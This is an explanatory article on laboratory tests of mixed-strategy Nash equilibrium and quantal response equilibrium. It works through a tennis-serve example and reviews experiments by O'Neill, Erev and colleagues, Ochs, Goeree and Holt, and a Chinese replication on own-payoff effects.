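# Experimental Tests of Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium in Games Without Pure Equilibria

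## What does a mixed-strategy equilibrium predict, and how can a laboratory test it?

A mixed-strategy equilibrium is game theory's solution for contests in which an opponent can exploit any predictable choice. Each player chooses at random, with probabilities determined by the game's payoffs. For more than half a century, experimenters have tested this solution by paying people, mostly students, to play small games in a laboratory, and the subjects' choices have often differed from its predictions. In 1995 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed an alternative, quantal response equilibrium, in which players sometimes make errors but choose better actions more often than worse ones, and correctly anticipate one another's errors. Much of the later work compares how well the two describe people's choices. Both start from the same kind of calculation, which a single tennis serve can illustrate.

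### A tennis serve as a game

Walker and Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, treat each point of a tennis match as a separate game. The server chooses whether to serve to the receiver's left or right while the receiver chooses, perhaps only subconsciously, which side to cover. Each combination of choices gives the server a certain chance of eventually winning the point, taking into account the return, the rally, and a second serve if the first is a fault. The table below uses illustrative numbers, with the server's percentage chance of winning the point first in each cell and the receiver's second.

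| | Receiver covers left | Receiver covers right |
|---|---|---|
| Server goes left | 50, 50 | 80, 20 |
| Server goes right | 90, 10 | 20, 80 |

These figures are the players' payoffs. They add up to 100 in every cell, so this is a constant-sum game, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. It is also a form of matching pennies, in which two people uncover coins and one wins if the coins match, the other if they don't. Here the receiver wants a match and the server wants a mismatch. The game is asymmetric because some matches and mismatches are worth more than others.

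Suppose first that each player uses a pure strategy, which means always choosing the same action. If the server always goes left and the receiver always covers left, the server does better by switching to the right, which raises the chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent. The receiver's best response, the choice with the highest payoff given what the other player does, is then to cover right. The server then does better by going left again, the receiver responds by covering left, and the cycle repeats. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, and no cell of this table meets that condition.

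An equilibrium does exist once the players may use mixed strategies, that is, choose among their actions with set probabilities. Let p be the probability that the server, who has the rows of the table, goes left, and q the probability that the receiver, who has the columns, covers left. The server's expected payoffs, averaged over what the receiver might do, are:

Going left: 50q + 80(1 − q) = 80 − 30q

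Going right: 90q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 70q

The payoff to a mixture is a weighted average of these two numbers. If one were larger, the server would do best to put all the weight on it and stop mixing. So a server who mixes must find them equal, which happens when 100q = 60. The receiver therefore covers left 60% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the receiver:

Covering left: 50p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 40p

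Covering right: 20p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 60p

These are equal when 100p = 70, so the server goes left 70% of the time. Substituting q = 0.6 into either of the server's expressions gives 62, so the server wins 62% of points.

A server who mixes 70–30 wins 62% of points against any receiver, and a receiver who mixes 60–40 holds any server to 62%. Equilibrium strategies in constant-sum games always give this kind of guarantee, which is why researchers also call equilibrium play in these games minimax play. But against a receiver who covers left exactly 60% of the time, a server who goes left on every point also wins 62%. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, explains that players in any mixed equilibrium have no reason to abandon their probabilities, but no positive incentive to stick to them either.

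### Each player's probabilities come from the other's payoffs

The two equations are peculiar in that each player's probability (p for the server, q for the receiver) depends only on the other player's payoffs.

Suppose the numbers are now cents that an experimenter pays out, and the experimenter raises the server's payoff from 80 to 120 when the server goes left and the receiver covers right, leaving the receiver's payoffs unchanged. In equilibrium, servers go left no more often than before, even though going left has become more attractive. The server is now indifferent when 120 − 70q = 20 + 70q, so q rises from 60% to about 71%. The receiver's equation has not changed, so p stays at 70%.

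It helps to imagine the adjustment. With receivers still at 60%, going left would earn the server 78 cents on average and going right only 62, so servers would crowd to the left. Receivers would notice and cover left more. The pull on the servers disappears only when receivers cover left 71% of the time, and receivers will go on splitting their choices only if servers return to 70%. (Nothing guarantees that real players would get there. The equilibrium is just the one place where the pulls on both sides vanish.)

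Rasmusen (1996), in *An Answer for the Self-test on Mixed Strategies*, gives his students a similar puzzle, in which the receiver still plays forehand 40% of the time after one of the receiver's payoffs rises from 9 to 90. His explanation is that the receiver chooses probabilities that give the server no reason to use a pure strategy, so those probabilities depend on the server's payoffs. Osborne argues that equal payoffs are a condition any stable pattern of play must satisfy, and that players do not set out to keep anyone indifferent. Osborne's reading is more useful to an experimenter, who can observe whether play has settled but cannot easily observe why a subject pressed a particular button.

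An own-payoff effect is a change in a player's choice frequencies caused by a change in that player's own payoffs. Nash equilibrium predicts no such effect in the altered tennis game, but experiments have repeatedly found own-payoff effects in similar games.

Testing for them requires a game that is not constant-sum. If the payoffs in each cell had to add to 100, raising the server's 80 to 120 would lower the receiver's payoff in that cell from 20 to −20. The receiver's equation would become 10 + 40p = 80 − 100p, and the server's predicted share of left serves would fall to 50%.

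| Version of the game | Server goes left | Receiver covers left | Server's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 60% | 62 |
| Server's 80 becomes 120, receiver's payoffs unchanged | 70% | 71% | 70 |
| Server's 80 becomes 120, total kept at 100 | 50% | 71% | 70 |

The drop to 50% illustrates how, in a two-by-two zero-sum game with a fully mixed equilibrium, raising one entry in the payoff table makes both players less likely to use the actions that lead to it. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern noticed this regularity in their founding book on game theory, and *Comparative statics of mixed-strategy equilibria in noncooperative two-person games* (1984) extended it to larger payoff tables. So a server who reacts to the change in a constant-sum experiment may be doing what Nash equilibrium requires. The theory predicts no reaction from the server only when the receiver's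 payoffs stay the same.

When payoffs don't have a constant sum, minimax and Nash equilibrium strategies can differ. In the middle row of the table, a cautious server who wants the highest guaranteed average would go left 50% of the time and secure 70 cents. In equilibrium, the server goes left 70% of the time and also averages 70 cents, but without the guarantee. A subject who departs from the Nash probabilities in such a game is therefore not necessarily confused.

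### What the data should look like

The equilibrium most directly predicts choice frequencies. In the original game, servers should go left 70% of the time and receivers should cover left 60% of the time, give or take sampling error. In 100 independent serves, anything from about 61 to 79 left serves would be consistent with the prediction. Unequal probabilities provide a stronger test than ordinary matching pennies, where the equilibrium is 50–50 and subjects who ignored the payoffs and picked sides arbitrarily would also match it.

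Equilibrium frequencies are easier to test in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the payoffs and can calculate how often each player should choose each action. Walker and Wooders point out that this calculation isn't possible for a real tennis match, because observers can't see which side the receiver has decided to cover and don't know the server's chance of winning the point for each of the four combinations of serve direction and side covered.

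Equilibrium also predicts that every action a player uses earns the same on average, and that any unused action earns no more. Left and right serves should both win 62% of points. If receivers covered left only half the time, left serves would win 65% and right serves 55%, so a gap between the server's win rates indicates an error in the receiver's mix. This test requires only data on choices and results, so researchers can apply it to professional tennis. Walker and Wooders found equal win rates there, but *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) rejected them.

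However, the test can miss sizeable errors. Walker and Wooders simulated a tennis game in which the receiver should cover left two-thirds of the time but does so only half the time. The server's win rates for the two directions then differ by only 7.5 percentage points (68.5% against 61%). A joint test on forty simulated sets of serves detected the deviation 58% of the time. When the simulated receivers covered left just 40% of the time, the detection rate rose to 98%. So when a study finds "equal" payoffs, the players may be near equilibrium, or the sample may be too small to show how far they are from it.

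The equilibrium also requires each choice to be independent of past choices. A server who goes left seventy times and then right thirty times matches the equilibrium frequencies but is easy to predict, as is one who repeats a fixed pattern of seven lefts and three rights. To detect such patterns, Walker and Wooders count runs, which are unbroken strings of the same choice. The sequence left, left, right, left has three runs. A random ordering of 70 left and 30 right serves has 43 runs on average. Many more runs would mean that the server switches sides too often, and many fewer would mean that the server switches too rarely.

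### Setting up the experiment

If subjects play the game only once, each makes a single choice. The experimenter can compare frequencies across the group but can't test whether choices are independent over time, and subjects have no chance to learn. Playing once also fits awkwardly with Osborne's presentation of the theory, in which an equilibrium is a steady state among players who know from experience how their opponents behave. Many experiments therefore repeat the game for dozens of rounds or more, and the experimenter then has to decide who plays whom.

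One option is to keep the same two people together. In Barry O'Neill's 1987 experiment, which Walker and Wooders reanalyse, 25 pairs each played a card game 105 times. Fixed pairs come closest to a tennis match, since each player can watch for the other's habits and exploit them. But repeated rounds against one person form a single long game, which may have equilibria of its own. Each round of O'Neill's game could end only in a win for one player or the other, and Walker and Wooders note that the only equilibrium of the whole sequence is for both players to mix independently in every round, in the same proportions as in a single round, whatever their attitudes to risk.

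There is no such assurance in games that are not constant-sum. In the altered tennis game, equilibrium play earns the server 70 and the receiver 38. If the receiver always covered right and the server went left six times in ten, the server would average 80 and the receiver 44. Both would gain, and two people who play each other repeatedly might well arrive at a similar arrangement. Holt (2005), in *Markets, Games, and Strategic Behavior*, reports similar behaviour among fixed pairs in a game where two friends want to meet but prefer different places. Over six rounds, four of the six pairs came to take turns, and the other two settled on one partner's favourite.

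Randomly rematching players after every round removes most of the scope for such deals. Jack Ochs did this in a 1995 experiment on own-payoff effects. In each game, sixteen subjects played 56 to 64 rounds against changing opponents and kept the same role throughout, according to the summary in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002). This design is close to Osborne's steady state, in which each round's players are drawn at random from two large populations.

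Changing opponents every round also weakens the pressure to randomise, because nobody can exploit a particular person's habits. A group could produce 70% left serves if seven people in ten always went left and the rest always went right. Osborne treats this as an equally good equilibrium. A game theory course from Open Yale Courses likewise lists population shares as one valid meaning of a mixed strategy, alongside literal randomising and an opponent's belief about what a player will do. Group averages can therefore match the theory even if no individual ever mixes, so experimenters who care about the difference have to examine each subject's choices separately.

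Payment matters because the theory assumes that the payoff table describes what the players want. Holt writes that most economists distrust experiments with hypothetical rewards. Research experiments generally pay subjects in cash according to their results, but the stakes of any one choice can be tiny. O'Neill paid the winner of each round a nickel. At that rate, a tennis server facing receivers who cover left 55% of the time instead of 60% would lose a quarter of a cent per point by serving to the worse side. Overlooking a quarter of a cent is a small mistake, which is one reason to want a theory in which small errors are common and large ones rare.

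Paying subjects in cash complicates the test because people may dislike risk. The earlier indifference equations use average amounts of money, but a risk-averse person values a gamble at less than its average payoff. A standard way to model this is to assume that the person values money by its square root. If the original payoffs were in cents and the server valued them this way, the receiver would have to cover left 65% of the time, rather than 60%, to keep the server indifferent. An experimenter who ignored risk aversion would count a receiver who covered left 65% of the time as having missed the equilibrium.

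Binary-lottery payment is meant to remove the problem. Subjects earn chances to win a fixed prize, so a payoff of 80 might mean an 80% chance of $10. Each subject then either wins the prize or doesn't, and anyone who wants the prize prefers a higher chance of winning it, however cautious they are. The original tennis game already works this way, because its payoffs are chances of winning a point. For the altered game, the experimenter would rescale the server's payoffs so that 120 means a 60% chance and 80 means a 40% chance.

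Ochs paid his subjects in lottery tickets of this kind. The method relies on people valuing a chance of winning in proportion to its probability, as expected utility theory assumes. Osborne describes a well-known violation in which a significant fraction of people, offered hypothetical millions, make pairs of choices that contradict this assumption. He adds that few people do so at stakes a research budget can cover. Goeree and colleagues call the experimental evidence that the procedure works "at best mixed", and they estimate subjects' attitudes to risk from their choices even when the subjects were paid in lottery tickets.

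## When do average choice frequencies come close to equilibrium?

Early laboratory tests gave mixed-strategy equilibrium little support. Erev, Roth and Slonim (2016), in *Minimax across a population of games*, list Patrick Suppes and Richard Atkinson's 1960 experiments among those in which the theory described behaviour poorly. Lieberman (1962), Messick (1967) and Fox (1972) had people play against a computer that followed its equilibrium mixture, and Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2011), in *Man versus Nash*, report that the people did not follow theirs. These tests were harsh, because every choice pays the same on average against such an opponent, and the experimenters did not always show subjects the full payoff table. Still, Barry O'Neill later remarked that by the mid-1960s the theory "had received so little support that laboratory tests ceased almost completely" (quoted in Levitt, List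 and Reiley, 2009, *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*).

### O'Neill's card game

In 1987 O'Neill published an experiment designed to avoid several weaknesses he saw in earlier ones. Two players each hold an ace, a two, a three and a joker, and each shows one card at the same time. The row player wins if both show jokers or if they show different number cards, counting the ace as a number. The column player wins in all other cases. The table gives the winner for each combination.

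| | Column shows ace | Column shows two | Column shows three | Column shows joker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row shows ace | Column | Row | Row | Column |
| Row shows two | Row | Column | Row | Column |
| Row shows three | Row | Row | Column | Column |
| Row shows joker | Column | Column | Column | Row |

The three number cards are interchangeable, so in equilibrium each player uses them equally often. Suppose the column player shows the joker with probability j. The row player's joker then wins with probability j, and a number card wins when the column player shows one of the other two numbers, with probability 2(1 − j)/3. These probabilities are equal when j = 0.4. The same calculation for the column player gives the same answer, so in equilibrium both players show the joker 40% of the time and each number card 20% of the time. The row player then wins 40% of rounds and the column player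 60%.

Levitt and colleagues explain that earlier experimenters had to assume that subjects cared only about their own earnings and valued money in proportion to its amount. O'Neill needed neither assumption, because a player in each round either won a nickel or won nothing. As with binary-lottery payment, cautious and bold players should both choose the card most likely to win. A subject with some sympathy for the opponent should do the same, unless they would rather the opponent got the nickel.

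A set of lecture slides, *Mixed-Strategy Equilibrium (MSE)*, gives the average frequencies over the 2,625 rounds that O'Neill's 25 pairs played:

| | Ace | Two | Three | Joker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Row players | 22.1% | 21.5% | 20.3% | 36.2% |
| Column players | 22.6% | 17.9% | 16.9% | 42.6% |

Subjects who picked cards blindly would have shown the joker 25% of the time, so O'Neill's subjects were clearly responding to the rules of the game. The remaining misses are small, though probably not accidental. If all the choices had been independent, chance would typically move each joker share by only about one percentage point, and the row players were almost four points too low. (A fitted quantal response model comes closer on the jokers, at 36.0% and 42.7%.)

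The overall win rate was also close to equilibrium. In the data that Walker and Wooders tabulate, row players won 41.0% of rounds, against a predicted 40%. This is limited evidence of equilibrium play, because row players would have won 7 rounds in 16, or about 44%, if both players had chosen all four cards equally often. Win rates for particular cards are more informative. Column players won about 63% of the rounds in which they played the joker and 56% of the others, when equilibrium requires 60% for both. The gap arose because row players played the joker too rarely, so the column player's joker won slightly more often than it would in equilibrium.

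Part of the remaining discrepancy may come from the cards. Both groups showed the ace more often than the two or the three, although the rules treat all three alike. Okano (2008), in *Minimax Play by Teams*, avoided this bias by replacing the cards with colours. Eighteen pairs of students in Tokyo played the same game. Over the 132 rounds Okano analysed, every combination of choices occurred within one or two percentage points of its predicted frequency. Levitt and colleagues also found averages within a few points of equilibrium when American students played the game with playing cards.

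The average choice frequencies in this game repeatedly come close to equilibrium. However, Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalysed the data on O'Neill's individual players and found much less support for the theory.

### Ten games drawn at random

O'Neill changed both the game and the experimental procedure, so either change could explain why his subjects' average choice frequencies came close to equilibrium. The same problem affects any comparison between experiments whose designers each chose their own payoffs, subjects and procedures. Erev and colleagues addressed it by using the same procedure throughout and selecting the games at random.

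They drew four random numbers between 0 and 1 and used them as the row player's chances of winning in the four cells of a two-by-two table. The column player won whenever the row player did not. Some draws gave one player an action that was at least as good as the other whatever the opponent did, so those games were not useful for testing mixed strategies. The experiment used the first ten games with a unique mixed equilibrium.

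Each subject played one game for 500 rounds against the same anonymous partner. Subjects were paid by binary lottery, with a prize of 4 cents per round in the United States and about 3 cents in Israel. Ninety pairs, nine for each game, saw the full table of probabilities and learned their partner's choice after every round. Another ninety pairs knew that such a table existed but saw only their own wins and losses, not the probabilities or their partner's choices.

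Erev and colleagues rejected equilibrium in every game, in both information conditions, and in the first 100 rounds, the last 100 and all 500 together. They also rejected it for each of the ninety fully informed pairs. But nine pairs played 500 rounds of each game, so even a small departure from equilibrium will be statistically significant, and the size of the departures is more useful to look at.

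For this they used a measure of distance. If p and q are the equilibrium probabilities that the row and column players choose the action labelled A, the distance between equilibrium and equal choice is:

√[(0.5 − p)² + (0.5 − q)²]

The same formula, with the observed frequencies in place of 0.5, measures how far the subjects missed equilibrium. In the ten games the distance from equal choice ranged from 0.12 to 0.57, and the misses grew with it almost in step. Over all 500 rounds, Erev and colleagues report a slope of 0.85, with a standard error of 0.09. (When they fit the two information conditions separately, the slopes are 0.79 and 0.78.)

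The slope would be 0 if everybody played equilibrium and 1 if everybody chose 50–50 in every game, since the miss would then always equal the distance from equal choice. The estimate of 0.85 is not statistically distinguishable from 1, which is a poor result for the theory. Thirteen games from earlier studies show the same pattern less strongly, with a slope of 0.55 and a standard error of 0.10. Erev and colleagues think that differences in procedure weakened the relationship in those studies. The earlier experimenters' choice of games may also have mattered, and ten new games are too few to determine whether it did.

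A slope near 1 does not mean that the subjects were tossing coins. In the tenth game, whose equilibrium is the furthest from equal choice, the row player's percentage chances of winning were:

| | Column chooses A | Column chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses A | 74 | 73 |
| Row chooses B | 20 | 87 |

In equilibrium, the row player chooses A 98.5% of the time and the column player 20.6%. In the first 100 rounds, fully informed row players chose A 79.8% of the time and column players 63.3%. By the distance measure, the subjects missed equilibrium by about 0.47, compared with 0.57 for random 50–50 choice. Row players were much closer to equilibrium than 50–50 choice, but column players were further from it because they chose A more than half the time.

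### How to read an apparent success

In ordinary matching pennies, the equilibrium is to play each action with equal probability, so subjects who choose at random also match it. The ten games suggest that a good fit is weaker evidence of equilibrium play the closer the equilibrium is to equal probabilities.

In the first of the ten games, the equilibrium shares of action A are 60.6% for row players and 45.4% for column players. Players who chose by tossing a coin would miss these by about 11 and 5 percentage points. In an experiment with only 50 choices per role, coin-tossing row players would pass a standard test of the equilibrium prediction about two times in three, and column players nine times in ten. An experimenter might well report that the theory had not been rejected. In the tenth game, coin-tossing row players would miss the equilibrium share by 48 points and fail the test.

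The table therefore compares the equilibrium prediction, the average choice, and what random choice would have produced. It covers O'Neill's game, the tenth random game, and Hide and Seek, a two-by-two game in which Levitt and colleagues' students should, in equilibrium, have played a red card two-thirds of the time in either role.

| Game and choice | Equilibrium | Observed average | Random choice |
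|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill, row player's joker | 40% | 36.2% | 25% |
| O'Neill, column player's joker | 40% | 42.6% | 25% |
| Hide and Seek, students' red card | 67% | 61% | 50% |
| Tenth random game, row player's A (first 100 rounds) | 98.5% | 79.8% | 50% |
| Tenth random game, column player's A (first 100 rounds) | 20.6% | 63.3% | 50% |

O'Neill's result holds up fairly well on this comparison, because his subjects covered most of the gap between blind choice and equilibrium, but this depends on what counts as blind choice. Someone who tossed a coin to decide between "joker" and "number" would show the joker 50% of the time, only ten points from the prediction. Treated as a choice between those two options, O'Neill's game has an equilibrium just 0.14 from equal choice, which would make it one of the easiest of the random games. His subjects still did better than the coin-tosser, but tossing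 a coin would have brought them much closer to equilibrium than blind choice would have brought the subjects in the tenth game.

### Why the misses grow with distance

Erev and colleagues suggest several reasons but do not claim to have separated them. The simplest is that some people choose more or less at random, and others choose the best reply to an opponent they believe to be random. They argue that both kinds of player will look like equilibrium players when the equilibrium is near 50–50. This is plainly true of the random choosers but less convincing for the others. In the first game, against a 50–50 opponent, the row player wins 66.5% of the time with A and 65% with B. Someone who reliably picked the best reply would choose A every time, which is far from 60.6%. The argument works only if people treat a 1.5-point difference as too small to matter.

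Another possibility is that subjects begin near equal choice and learn slowly. They try both actions, favour whichever has paid better, and need many rounds to move far from equal choice. If the equilibrium is close to 50–50, they start near it. The results of the poorly informed pairs fit this account. These subjects had never seen the payoff table, yet they missed equilibrium by about as much as the informed subjects, which suggests that knowing the table did not lead the informed subjects to work out the solution. Formal learning models build on this idea of slow learning from payoffs.

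Because both players learn at the same time, slow learning can also move one of them away from equilibrium. Suppose that both players in the tenth game start by choosing A and B equally often. The row player then wins 73.5% of the time with A and 53.5% with B, and so should choose A more often, which is a change toward equilibrium. The column player wins 53% of the time with A and only 20% with B, and so should also choose A more often. But the column player chooses A just 20.6% of the time in equilibrium, so this change is away from equilibrium.

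The column player does better with A than with B unless the row player chooses A more than 98.5% of the time, so even occasional mistakes by the row player make A the better choice. When the row player chooses A, the column player's choice hardly matters, because the column player wins 26% of the time with A and 27% with B. When the row player chooses B, the column player wins 80% of the time with A and only 13% with B.

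The subjects' averages agree with this. Row players chose A 79.8% of the time, so a column player could expect to win about 37% of rounds with A and 24% with B. The column players' actual mixture gave them a win rate of about 32%, compared with about 27% if they had switched to the equilibrium mixture. Their 43-point deviation from equilibrium was therefore a sensible response to the row players' 19-point deviation. The row players' deviation was harder to justify, because against those column players A won about 74% of the time and B about 45%.

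This kind of pull occurs in any two-by-two game with a single, fully mixed equilibrium whenever both players start nearer to 50–50 than the equilibrium is. One player's better reply leads towards equilibrium, while the other's leads away from it until the first player reaches the equilibrium frequencies. Erev and colleagues conjecture that the more extreme the equilibrium, the longer this takes and the larger the errors in the meantime.

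The errors had not disappeared after 500 rounds. For the fully informed pairs, the line fitted to the first 100 rounds implies an error of about 0.11 in a game like the first and 0.45 in a game like the tenth. The line for the last 100 rounds implies errors of 0.04 and 0.41. These estimates suggest that experience nearly eliminated the error in the easy game and barely reduced it in the hard one, but they are rough because there is only one observation per game. The method of payment may have slowed learning. Erev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player is tempted to betray the other, where subjects learned more slowly when they earned chances of a prize than when they earned fixed amounts with the same average value.

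Fixing one player's strategy lets researchers study the other's learning separately. Shachat and colleagues had pairs of students play each other for 23 rounds and then, without telling them, replaced each partner with a computer that played the equilibrium mixture for the remaining 177. In one of their two games, equilibrium requires both players to choose left two-thirds of the time. Over the last 100 rounds, row players chose left about 59% of the time and column players about 41%, both below the equilibrium rate. Both actions paid the same on average against the computer, so the students no longer had a payoff reason to move in either direction. In *A hidden Markov model for the detection of pure and mixed strategy*, Shachat, Swarthout and Wei (2014) used the same games with subjects who knew they were facing a computer, and estimated that equal-probability play was again more common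 than equilibrium play.

In the other game the equilibrium is itself 50–50, and the theory predicted play better, at least for one role. In the 2011 study, Shachat and colleagues estimated that more than 80% of the players in that role were choosing with equal probabilities by the end. Players in the other role mostly chose either the equal mixture or a safe action that guaranteed them the average equilibrium payoff.

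## What happens when only one player's payoff changes?

An experimenter can learn more by comparing two versions of a game that differ only in one of the row player's payoffs. Subjects who toss coins will play both versions the same way, and so will row players in equilibrium, like the server in the altered tennis game. If row players respond to the change in their own payoff, they are neither tossing coins nor playing the equilibrium.

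### Ochs's three games

Ochs (1995), in *Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria*, used the following payoffs, with the row player's first in each cell:

| | Column chooses Left | Column chooses Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses Up | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row chooses Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

X was 1, 4 or 9, depending on the game. When X is 1 this is ordinary matching pennies. Let p be the probability of Up and q the probability of Left. The column player's expected payoffs are:

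Left: 1 − p

Right: p

These are equal only when p = 0.5, and X does not appear in either. (As in O'Neill's game, the column player's attitude to risk doesn't matter either.) The row player's expected payoffs are:

Up: qX

Down: 1 − q

These are equal when q = 1/(1 + X), so the whole adjustment falls on the column player:

| X | Up in equilibrium | Left in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
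| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 9 | 50% | 10% |

The sixteen subjects in each of Ochs's games stated how many of their next ten plays would go to each action, rather than choosing a single action each round. A subject who wanted to mix 60–40 could therefore specify that directly. Goeree and colleagues add that Ochs chose the lottery prizes so that row and column players could expect to earn the same.

With X at 1, both groups chose each action about half the time. In the other games the row players chose Up more often the more it paid, which is the own-payoff effect. For the game with X at 4, Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, gives the frequencies that McKelvey and Palfrey used in their 1995 analysis:

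| Rounds | Row players choosing Up | Column players choosing Left |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 20% |

Over these 52 rounds, row players chose Up about 56% of the time and column players chose Left about 35% of the time. The column players moved roughly half as far as the predicted shift from 50% to 20%, and the row players moved six points when equilibrium predicted no change. The drop to 45.5% at the end is hard to interpret because it covers only four rounds and eight row players.

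The row players had good reason to favour Up, which earned 1.39 per play against opponents who chose Left 35% of the time, while Down earned 0.65. In theory, column players should choose Left less often until this advantage disappears, but they never reduced it enough. Both groups moved towards the better action, but each would have earned more by moving further. For column players, Right earned 0.56 per play and Left 0.44. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber found an own-payoff effect again when they repeated Ochs's games with different stakes in 2000.

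### Goeree and Holt's single plays

The effect was far larger in an experiment that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published in 2001, in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*. The article pairs games in which people behave as the theory predicts with similar games in which they do not. One set consists of three matching pennies games, with payoffs in cents:

| | Column chooses Left | Column chooses Right |
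|---|---|---|
| Row chooses Top | V, 40 | 40, 80 |
| Row chooses Bottom | 40, 80 | 80, 40 |

V is 80 in the symmetric game, 320 in the high-payoff game and 44 in the low-payoff game. The column player's payoffs never change, so row players should choose Top half the time in all three. If q is the probability that the column player chooses Left, the row player is indifferent when 40 + (V − 40)q = 80 − 40q, which simplifies to q = 40/V. Column players should therefore choose Left 50% of the time in the symmetric game, 12.5% in the high-payoff game and 91% in the low-payoff game.

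Leng, Lian and colleagues (2023) report in *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* that fifty subjects, in five groups of ten, each played once against a randomly chosen opponent. Each role had 25 people, so one person's choice changes the observed frequency for that role by four percentage points.

| Game | Top, equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
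|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (V = 80) | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| High payoff (V = 320) | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| Low payoff (V = 44) | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

The other two games suggest that the theory's apparent success in the symmetric game was a coincidence. The row players chose as if they expected their opponents to toss a coin. Against a coin-tosser, Top earns an average of 180 cents in the high-payoff game and 42 in the low-payoff game, while Bottom earns 60 in both. Both actions earn 60 in the symmetric game, the only one in which the row players split evenly.

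Top was also the better choice in the high-payoff game, though only narrowly. Four of the 25 column players chose Left, which made Top worth 85 cents on average and Bottom 74. If only three had chosen Left, Bottom would have been slightly better.

### Why column players seem to anticipate the shift

The column players came much closer to their equilibrium frequencies, even though their own payoffs had not changed. In equilibrium, a column player must be indifferent between Left and Right, but these players had a reason to prefer Right. With 96% of row players choosing Top, Right earned 78 cents on average and Left earned 42. The column players' frequencies therefore don't show that half the subjects were playing the equilibrium.

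A simpler explanation is that the column player expects 320 cents to attract the row player to Top, and so chooses Right to avoid the match. In the low-payoff game, the same reasoning leads to Left. Equilibrium analysis also predicts shifts in these directions, but in equilibrium column players choose Right just often enough to stop row players from favouring Top. Goeree and Holt's column players appear instead to have chosen Right because they expected row players to favour Top.

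Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, asked subjects what they expected their opponents to do, because choices alone can't show this. Their games have the same form as Ochs's, with every 1 in the table replaced by 20 and X set at 80, 40, 10, 5, 2 or 1. The X = 80 game is Ochs's X = 4 game with all payoffs multiplied by 20. Of the 164 subjects, mostly undergraduates in New York, 110 stated beliefs as well as choosing actions. These 110 first played 20 rounds. In another 40 rounds, they stated how likely an opponent from the first part was to choose a given action, and then chose their own. An accurate belief gave them the best chance of winning an extra $5. They received no feedback until the end, so they could not have learned their beliefs from experience.

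Column players overwhelmingly expected Up when X was large and Down when it was small. They were right about the direction of the shift but greatly overestimated its size, because row players' choices stayed fairly close to 50–50 in every version. Row players made a smaller mistake in the other direction, expecting column players to be slightly closer to 50–50 than they were. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, by contrast, nearly all row players did choose the high-payoff action.

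Friedman and Ward's explanation is that column players imagine a naive opponent who picks the best reply to someone choosing by coin toss, while row players think one step further. To test this, they included games that can be solved by ruling out actions that are always worse than another, and every subject faced the same decisions in these games. Subjects randomly assigned to the row role reasoned much more deeply in them than subjects assigned to the column role, so the experience of playing as the row player probably caused the difference. In a 2025 version of the paper, they attribute the pattern of beliefs to salience, meaning that a conspicuous payoff draws attention to an action.

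The stated beliefs were not very stable. In the 2024 version, Friedman and Ward report that each subject's stated beliefs ranged over 23 percentage points, on average, across five repetitions of the same game. Asking about beliefs may also change how people play. Rutström and Wilcox (2008) found that it did in a repeated asymmetric matching pennies game, but only for the player whose two actions had very unequal possible payoffs. In Friedman and Ward's experiment that is the row player, so this objection applies less to the evidence on column players' beliefs.

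### Repeating the games in China

Leng and colleagues repeated Goeree and Holt's high-payoff and low-payoff games at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2012. Each subject played each game for 50 rounds, always in the same role, and could see their own past results. The instructions described the payoffs in sentences, without a table. Partners changed every round in two sessions of 42 subjects each, and stayed the same for all 50 rounds of a game in two other sessions of 40 subjects each.

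| | Top, high payoff | Top, low payoff | Left, high payoff | Left, low payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 91% |
| Goeree and Holt, one play | 96% | 8% | 16% | 80% |
| China, changing partners | 53% | 40% | 27% | 72% |
| China, fixed partners | 49% | 45% | 32% | 66% |

Leng and colleagues conclude that row players facing the large payoff showed essentially no own-payoff effect. In the high-payoff game with changing partners, the rate at which they chose Top was statistically indistinguishable from 50%. Leng and colleagues estimate that the rate in earlier repeated experiments exceeded 50% by about 10 to 15 percentage points.

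However, an own-payoff effect is a difference between games, and testing each game separately against 50% can miss it. With changing partners, row players chose Top 13 percentage points more often when it paid more. The gap was larger in the first round, when some row players faced the high-payoff game and others the low-payoff game. Leng and colleagues' percentages imply that 23 of 41 chose Top in the high-payoff game and 13 of 41 in the low-payoff game. There does seem to have been an effect, though it was much weaker than in Goeree and Holt's experiment.

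The 53% is not strong evidence of equilibrium play either, since players choosing at random would also come close to 50%. In equilibrium, Top and Bottom would also earn the same, but Top earned row players about 1.14 yuan a round and Bottom 0.69, because column players chose Left 27% of the time, more than twice the equilibrium rate. By choosing Top only about half the time, row players gave up roughly a fifth of a yuan per round. Column players did move towards equilibrium as they gained experience, and the trend was statistically significant in three of the four sequences of 50 rounds with changing partners.

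Leng and colleagues suggest that culture may explain why their results differ from American ones. They cite psychological experiments in which Chinese subjects were better than Americans at taking another person's perspective, and a player who considers the opponent's payoffs should be less drawn to a large payoff of their own. But they had no comparison group in another country, and their subjects were unusually familiar with game theory. All of them said they had heard of it, and 32% had taken a course in it. Row players who had taken a course were about nine percentage points closer to equilibrium, although this difference was only weakly significant.

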